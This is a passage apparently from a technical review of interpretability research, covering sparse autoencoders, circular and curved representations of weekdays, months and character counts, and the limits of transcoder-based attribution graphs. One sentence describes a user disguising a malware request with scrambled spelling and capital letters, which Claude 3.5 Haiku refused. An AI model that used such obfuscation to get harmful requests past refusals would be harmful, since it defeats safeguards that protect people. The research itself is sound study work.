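Part of the difficulty is that autoencoders are trained to minimise squared error, which counts all variation in the activations, whether or not it affects the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 Small and trained the dictionary to minimise the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, plus the usual sparsity penalty.

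At layer 6, three dictionaries raised the model's loss by similar amounts but needed very different numbers of latents:

| What the dictionary learned to match | Active latents per token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and the activations at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The dictionary trained only on predictions left a very large error. After the first token, its reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the activations, so the squared error was at least 47% of the activations' squared length. Much of this error is harmless because GPT-2 rescales activations before each sublayer. But the directions of the reconstructions were also much less accurate than those of the ordinary dictionary, and this did not make the predictions worse.

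This dictionary might lead to the right predictions through unusual computation in later layers, where activations did differ from the original ones. The dictionary trained to match later layers as well is better evidence, because its errors at those layers were very close to the ordinary dictionary's and it used about half as many latents. An ordinary dictionary therefore uses many of its latents to represent variation that GPT-2 Small doesn't need for its predictions.

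Braun and colleagues traced one case of this at layer 10. They plotted the latents of two dictionaries on a map that puts similar directions close together, and found a region with 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and only 2 from the one trained on predictions and later layers. The latents had no obvious theme, but they all pointed partly away from the direction in which activations vary most.

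To see whether that direction mattered, the team replaced each activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text, at every position after the first. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 highest-variance directions they tested. After the first position, the dictionary trained on predictions and later layers also largely left out this component, and its reconstruction had a correlation of only 0.26 with the original.

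The test shows only that the exact value along the direction with the most variance is unimportant after the first token. Much of that variance comes from enormous values on the first token, which the test left unchanged and both dictionaries reconstructed well. The replacement values came from real text, so the model may still need a value in the normal range. Still, a dictionary that lost this component would have a larger error but leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Shi and colleagues cite the case as a reason to measure variance and behavioural effects separately.

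### Small components with large effects

The opposite can happen too. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a small part of a concept's representation that has a large effect on what Claude says. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

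$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ measures how a small change in the layer-$\ell$ activation at position $t$ affects the final-layer activation at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged across a thousand prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each vocabulary token. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

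The vector for each concept was the activation recorded after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, minus the average activation for 100 other concepts. A sum of 16 Jacobian-lens directions approximated this vector, and the remainder was kept separately. The sum accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

Then they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they exchanged part of the representation of the chosen item for the matching part of another item that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. The trial counted as a success if the new item reached the top five:

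| What the researchers exchanged | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The small component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder, with about 93% of the variance | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the Jacobian-lens directions. When the researchers kept the activation's coordinates along the relevant directions at their original values throughout the model, swapping the remainder had no effect.

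The researchers scaled all the exchanges to the same size. The remainder is normally nearly four times as long as the small component, so the percentages compare the effects of equally large changes and do not measure how much each part normally contributes. The test also favours the small component, because the researchers chose its directions for their effect on words and then asked the model for a word.

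The remainder may be important for other tasks, because a model can use a component for some tasks and not others. When researchers suppressed the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, Claude classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it did much worse at problems that require several unspoken steps of reasoning.

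The researchers separated the components with directions calculated from Claude's own responses, so this remainder is not a sparse autoencoder's error. Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment leaves open whether any particular dictionary misses the small component. A dictionary could easily miss it, since losing all of it would leave only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance unexplained, well below the total error of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To find out whether one does, researchers would have to repeat the exchange using an autoencoder's reconstruction and its error as the two parts.

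## Whether models compute with circles and curves

The circle that activations for the days of the week form is the best-known structure that doesn't fit a dictionary of single directions. If a model computes with such circles, a list of separate latents doesn't explain the computation, even if it reconstructs the activations well. But a circle in a plot of activations doesn't prove that the model computes with it, because circles can also arise from the statistics of text.

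Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*, explain how this happens for the months. The chance that two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Call it $f(i-j)$ for months $i$ and $j$, counting the difference around the year and treating earlier and later alike. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} f(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} \;=\; \lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

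for some number $\lambda$, and the same equation holds with sines. The cosine and sine of a month's place in the year are therefore natural components (eigenvectors) of the table of co-occurrences, with equal weight. A word-embedding model that compresses this table will tend to keep both or neither, and plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle. Such a model never has to add months. To find out whether a language model uses its circle, researchers have to change the circle and see what happens to the answers.

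### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues did this with prompts that require arithmetic on a cycle, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each of the seven weekdays with durations of one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and pairing each of the twelve months with durations of one to twelve months gives 144.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct, of 49 | Month prompts correct, of 144 |
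|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it does no better than guessing. The circles alone are clearly not enough for the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the team took the five directions in which activations on the day or month token varied most. They fitted a linear map from these five directions to a circle, with the days at equal angles. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. They measured how far the model's scores shifted from the old correct answer to the new one.

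In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than copying all five directions from the Thursday prompt. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

The team also tested the plane found by clustering latents. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane (more negative means a larger effect). When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03), but the plane from the latents still gave −2.32. So the model does use this plane, which the dictionary had split into separate latents.

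This experiment shows that the circle can carry the identity of the day to later layers, but not that those layers add two days by rotating the circle. The team also set activations to points all over the plane, inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. But the answer has to be one of seven days, so the plane will divide into seven regions regardless of what the positions between the days represent.

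### Seven states or a continuous ring

Two results had suggested that the positions between days are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven days and found that the model's output changed smoothly as they moved an activation along it.

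Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested both ideas, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They built the curve in the same way but moved the activation at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the ring now had very unequal effects, with the output hardly changing near each day and changing quickly in between. When they moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output, the response was smoother. Late layers turn activations into scores fairly directly, so a blend of two days there gives a blend of two answers. At layer 2, later layers can still pull the blend towards one day or the other.

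They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28,

$$s(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial x_{28}}{\partial x_{2}} \right\rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that changes in every direction count. Around the ring, this sensitivity has seven minima, one at each day. The minima extend inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. Since real activations tend to sit on plateaus of low sensitivity, the points between days look like activations that the model doesn't normally produce.

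This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Much of the pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names. It shrank but did not disappear when the team excluded those scores. Researchers also don't know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity is a reliable sign of a normal activation.

The experiments with clock times are more direct. They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. If the centre of each day's cluster stood for noon, midnight should lie halfway to the next day. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so midnight should be shifted by 22 to 30 degrees, but the largest shift for any hour was 6.3 degrees. The shifts went in the expected direction, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of about the same size. The weekday plane contained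 only 0.2% of the variation between hours.

The model doesn't seem to use the small shift either. Given "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", it predicts an hour. Moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large move outside the plane, along the direction from late to early, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier, and the opposite move made it 1.1 hours later.

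To test whether the positions between days might instead represent uncertainty, the team wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke and did not cross to the other. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

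Finally, the team checked whether ordinary text puts activations between the days. They took 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The typical scatter within one day was 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so activations seemed to fall between days. To remove any shift that the preceding text causes equally for all days, the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, about half the distance from a day to the midpoint between it and the next. So the context mostly moves the whole ring rather than turning it.

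The days are still in calendar order, and moving an activation from one day's position to another's still changes the answer. There is also still a case for calling the arrangement a multidimensional feature, because the scores that Engels and colleagues used don't require continuity. If seven equally common points form a heptagon, at most two of them (29%) fall in any one narrow band, far fewer than in a mixture. But the angle does not seem to be a continuous measure of time. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

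Their result also makes weekdays a poor example of structure that autoencoders can't reconstruct, because a spoke is a fixed direction with a variable strength, which is what a latent can represent.

### Circles of numbers instead of months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as numbers rather than by going around the circle of months. To answer "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

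They located the addition by searching for small subspaces (up to eight dimensions in the case of months) that they could swap between prompts with predictable results. Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping one such subspace on the last token changes the starting month but not the number of months to add. This works more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate drops by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer appears. But they could not reliably find a circle of months on the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

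If the model really represents 14 at layer 18, that representation should also work in another task. When the team copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, copying from the question about August into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. The model had often computed the right sum even for questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October. In those cases, it made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

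The model also represents the sum on circles, but these have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10, but the circle with period 20 separates them. The team identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP, that compute the positions on these circles for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The team could also change the answer by setting the positions to those of a different sum, although they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the activation matter too.

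This is more consistent with the experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B than it may seem. Engels and colleagues changed the circle on the day token in early layers, where Feucht and colleagues also found a circle. The model can store the input month on one circle and compute the sum on others. A researcher who saw the circle of months and assumed the model rotates it would get the algorithm wrong.

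Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve a model's arithmetic by making its number circles more regular. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions about months, with sums up to 96. They then trained a small add-on to the model to move its layer-18 activations towards perfect circles, without giving it the correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from training on the answers directly.

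However, copying just the tidier circles into the original model only raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 most-changed directions recovered most of the improvement. So training towards the circles also changed something outside them, and the original model's mistakes were not simply due to untidy circles.

### Counting the characters in a line

Much stronger evidence that a model computes with curves comes from predicting where lines end in text with a fixed line width, a task people do by eye. The model receives only tokens, without their lengths, so it has to learn to count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

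In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the text were about element 50, "tin" would fit, because it would bring the line to 46.

The model first estimates the number of characters since the last newline. In the first layer, several attention heads attend to that newline for some number of tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens. They switch at different points, so together they indicate how many tokens have passed. The heads convert this to characters at about four per token and correct for long and short words. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

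The model stores the count along a curve in activation space. The team averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions contained 95% of the variance of these averages. The curve twists through these dimensions somewhat like a helix. Storing the counts along a straight line would require enormous activations at the far end to keep neighbouring counts far enough apart, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The output of each first-layer head lies close to a straight line, and adding these outputs together produces the curve.

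Next, the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores on the newline tokens. An attention head decides where to attend by taking dot products between transformed activations. A two-dimensional version shows why a curve helps. Put count $c$ at the point $v_c = (\cos c\theta, \sin c\theta)$ and width $k$ at $v_k$ on the same circle, and let the head rotate the count forward by $\varepsilon$ steps. The dot product is then

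$$(R_\varepsilon v_c)\cdot v_k = \cos\big((k - c - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big)$$

and it peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width is. If the count and width were plain numbers on a line, the dot product would be proportional to $ck$, which just keeps growing along the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that line up the two curves in this way, with a small offset.

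One such head is not enough, because a cosine takes the same values on both sides of its peak. For example, one head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances that matter.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining, $i$, and the length of the next word, $j$, lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If each were a straight line, with perpendicular unit directions $u$ and $w$, the decision would be a single dot product:

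$$(i\,u + j\,w)\cdot(w - u) = j - i$$

A positive result means that the word doesn't fit. In the example, 8 characters remain, so counting a space with each word, "aluminum" gives $9 - 8 = 1$ and "tin" gives $4 - 8 = -4$. The real subspaces curve slightly, but given one place where a line should end and one where it shouldn't, a flat boundary still ranks them correctly 91% of the time.

The team tested the account by changing the activations. Deleting the count subspace in an early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the count within its six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. They also looked for text that would confuse the counting heads and noticed that these heads sometimes attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example drew the heads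 away from the newline and disrupted the prediction, which would be hard to foresee without knowing the mechanism. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols like "@@".

### Ten latents or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found all this through latents. They had tried starting with probes but did not know what to look for, or that the width would be stored on the newlines. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, shared across layers, they found ten that respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and mixing neighbouring latents reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks.

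The two descriptions agree about what the model does, but the one in latents is much longer. With ten latents for the count and ten for the width, a reader would have to look at 100 connections to see what a single rotation does. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". The latents were also hard to interpret individually. The team saw dozens that were vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with controlled line widths.

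The curve is therefore not a clear example of unexplained variance. Ten latents capture its shape, though the team compared averages over many tokens, which can hide errors on individual tokens. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the count in much the same way. If wider dictionaries wasted their extra latents on curves, as Michaud and colleagues feared, each latent should have covered a smaller range of the count as the dictionaries grew. Some latents did split, but by line width rather than into finer ranges.

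The geometric description also has limits. The team could draw the curve because they knew which variable to plot. They had no equivalent for choosing the next word, so they relied on latents for that part of the task.

### Line breaking in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the study on public models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line ends that each model predicted and the best $R^2$ of a linear probe for the character count.

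| Model | Line ends predicted | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (range for the Gemma 3 family) | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for the GPT-2 family) | 0.36 | 6 |

Most of these models have a smooth curve like Haiku's, though flatter, with three dimensions capturing at least 94% of the variance of the average activations. In GPT-2, three dimensions capture 79%. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the directions of the count latents span nearly all of the curve. Checking the span is a weaker test than reconstructing the curve, because the encoder might not activate those latents at the right strengths.

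The table also shows that how easily a count can be read from a model is a poor guide to how the model uses it. The count is about equally readable in the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line ends. Gemma 3 4B has a poor probe score, although it belongs to a family that does the task well. T-Tech's study reproduces the curve but not the mechanism. It did not change any activations, and its data cover only one line width, so they can't show how a model compares the count with the width.

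Two other studies connect the curve with behaviour. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines and found that the curve emerged at the same point in training as accurate line breaking. Todd and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to move its representations of character counts towards an ideal helix, again without training on the answers. The model's average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. This supports the idea that the count matters for the task, but the experiment with months suggests that such training can also help by changing other things.

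### Brackets, tables and sizes of numbers

Character counts could be a special case. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B: how deeply brackets are nested, how far code is indented, the row and column in a table, and the size of a number, rounded down to a power of ten.

They averaged the activations for each value, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and found quite different shapes. For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction explained more than 90% of the variance. Indentation needed two or three directions. The size of a number needed four or five, and the values followed no clear order along them. In the Gemma models, between 9 and 15 of the top 20 latents for brackets were selective for particular depths. For the size of a number, up to 12 of 20 were selective,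 but none rose or fell steadily with the size.

Brackets and columns seem to replicate the curve for character counts less closely than Bassi and Tomar say. If one direction holds over 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's character count needed six dimensions. For brackets in Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 stands apart. Much of that line may therefore reflect only whether text is inside brackets.

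They also looked for heads that transform these shapes, by comparing the distances between values before and after a head's query transformation. Their twist score is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is zero if the head preserves the shape. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B, but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's strongly twisting heads kept the indentation levels in order. For the size of a number, its heads twisted almost as much (0.72) but scrambled the order, so a high twist score is not enough to identify a mechanism like Haiku's.

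Swapping the three main directions between tokens with different values made probes much less accurate, reducing their accuracy at least 28 times as much as swapping three random directions did. But this test measures only whether a probe can still read the value. Bassi and Tomar did not check whether the model's own predictions changed, so the model may not use these shapes.

### Recovering known curves with autoencoders

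Bhalla and colleagues, who found that autoencoders spread known curves over many overlapping latents, tested nine properties at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. These included about 900 colours, 199 years, 150 temperatures and some 4,000 pairs of geographical coordinates. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and ages and temperatures a line. Moving activations between neighbouring values gradually changed the model's words, for example from "cold" to "warm". The weekday results make this gradual change weaker evidence of a continuous representation, especially at a layer well past the middle of the model.

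They trained 25 autoencoders of five types (L1, JumpReLU, TopK and two variants of TopK) on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and used the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance. The limit on active latents seems to be part of the reason for the dilution. They also tested TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. These autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. They broke the shapes up when fewer were active and used redundant latents when more were. A single limit is unlikely to suit every shape in a language model, where nobody knows how many shapes are present on a given token.

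The individual directions of different autoencoders matched poorly, but on activations from a known curve, their latents encoded position along the curve in very similar ways. If each training run divides the same curve differently, this could explain part of the instability between runs.

It also suggests looking for groups of latents instead of single ones. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of activity instead. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, they fitted

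$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active on its own, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together or apart, once the other latents are taken into account. Both signs of $J_{ij}$ are informative because latents for different pieces of one curve may never be active together.

In a small test with nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures, this method separated the three groups clearly, while grouping the latents by the similarity of their directions did not. On a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to several things at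 once and blur the groups. Like the earlier search for circles, it can't find a curve that lies in the reconstruction error.

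## How much of the computation other methods account for

If another method can describe what a sparse autoencoder misses, the gap came from a limit of the autoencoder rather than of the model. But a method can also shrink the measured gap without describing any of what was missed. These two outcomes are easy to confuse, especially in diagrams of a model's computation.

### Transcoders that write to many layers

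An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP at a single layer. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers in a row, so a set of per-layer transcoders needs a new latent for that feature at each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to avoid this repetition. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

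$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Here $z^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$. The largest such transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. One for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active per token, and its error was 21.7%.

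A demanding test replaces every MLP with its reconstruction and runs the model with attention working as usual. The 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the prompts. The team used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so ordinary text would probably give a higher figure. The interpretability company Goodfire reports 59% for GPT-2 Small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. An error of 11.5% changes the top token this often because it builds up from layer to layer.

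### Exact graphs that explain little

A stand-in that matches the original model only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, with error nodes that add the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model, which makes the direct effects between latents linear. They draw these effects as arrows in a diagram called an attribution graph.

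The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly on the input it was built for, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and the transcoder has learned $2x$. On an input of 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error node adds the missing 3. If the input changes to 4 and the error node still adds 3, the corrected version outputs $8 + 3 = 11$ instead of 16. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that for real models, too, the corrected version matches the original only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input.

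The real test of a graph is whether it predicts the effects of changing the model's activations. Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in both the corrected version and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries seemed to do slightly worse, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs better.

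Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Other gaps don't show up as error nodes, so a graph could have none and still leave out the step that matters. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

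### Shorter paths and higher scores

Ameisen and colleagues score graphs by how much influence comes from labelled nodes. They first make all the arrow weights positive and scale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these weights, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives clear definitions of the two scores. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or input tokens instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is one minus the path figure introduced earlier, so it is the share of influence that avoids error nodes all the way from the input tokens to the output. For the 18-layer model, with 10 million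 latents of either kind, the figures were:

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Mean path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The replacement score rose by almost two thirds while completeness hardly changed, mainly because shorter paths have fewer chances to meet an error node. If one cross-layer step replaces seven steps, and 5% of the input to each step comes from an error node, the share that avoids errors rises from $0.95^7$, or 70%, to 95%, even though the 5% is still unexplained.

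The same sum roughly reproduces the published scores. If completeness is the chance of avoiding an error node at each step, a path of average length avoids them all with a probability of $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer transcoders and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer one. Shortening the paths alone, with completeness still at 0.78, would give 0.56. By this estimate, shorter paths account for about four fifths of the gain. (The estimate is crude. Ameisen and colleagues list the figures beside example graphs, a different one for path length than for the scores, so they may not be averages over many prompts.)

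Scores from different models are even harder to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These transcoders scored better than the one for the 18-layer model even though they had larger errors, explaining only 70–80% of the variance. In the study of turn-averaged autoencoders, both scores rose as conversations got longer, and the researchers don't know why. The scores might have risen only because longer conversations spread the computation over more latents.

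Pruning a graph to make it readable also lowers its completeness score. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.70.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct judgement for Haiku. The team got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Reconstruction error can't explain all the failures on the other prompts, because fixed attention patterns also cause failures. Sometimes the cause is unclear. When Haiku wrote rhyming poems, the team found latents for a planned rhyme in about half of the cases. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the plan, or there may have been no plan.

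### A false circuit with no error

When a cross-layer transcoder shortens a path, it may be merging steps that really are repeated or skipping a step that the model carries out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows a transcoder skipping such a step in a small network whose workings were set by hand.

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. Its first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. Its second layer takes those two results and outputs "true" only if both pairs differ.

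Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer latents. It had learned a lookup table in which four latents each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is "true" and wrote the results of both layers directly.

The penalty favors the lookup table because, on an input such as $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the table needs only one active latent, while a faithful description needs three (one for each differing pair and one for the conclusion). Extra outputs also add little to the penalty, which usually depends on the length of all of a latent's output vectors joined together. A latent that writes one unit to each of four layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate latents would have a total of 4.

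If researchers erase the results of the first layer, the real network can no longer output "true", but according to the lookup table the answer should not change. The reconstruction error is zero, so it can't show that the lookup table is wrong.

It is less certain that this happens in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer had over three times as many active latents as many later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

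The researchers also compared the two methods on the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These were also active on a licence the researchers had made up, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these latents and suggested that the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer graph could contain a step that the model doesn't perform. But the effect of suppressing the latents suggests that the model uses something like them.

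Goodfire's comparison used a known mechanism. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier research had found neurons that favour years after the starting year. The most influential latent in the cross-layer transcoder promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another worked only for starting years ending in 06 to 14. Together, such latents might produce the right answers, but someone reading them would describe a set of special cases rather than a general rule for comparing years. Goodfire picked these latents from a single prompt, which may have made them look more specialised than the whole set is.

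Ameisen and colleagues had seen the risk in their own graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder was much easier to read, but it left out this interaction.

### Circuits that differ from one example to the next

Even an accurate graph for one prompt might not describe how the model does the task in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition and science questions. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani used Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents at each of the 26 layers. For every example, they kept the 10% of scored latents with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The circuit for a task consisted of the latents kept in at least half of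 its examples.

On average, only 17.3% of the latents kept for one example belonged to the task's circuit. This overlap was 41% for addition but 2–5% for the science questions and for logic problems. The team tried dictionaries four times as wide on three tasks, and the overlap did not increase. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, the overlap was at least 91% on every task, but those circuits were no more important for their own task than for the others.

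A shared circuit can miss latents that matter in individual examples. In the name-completion task, removing all 256 shared latents left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary between examples.

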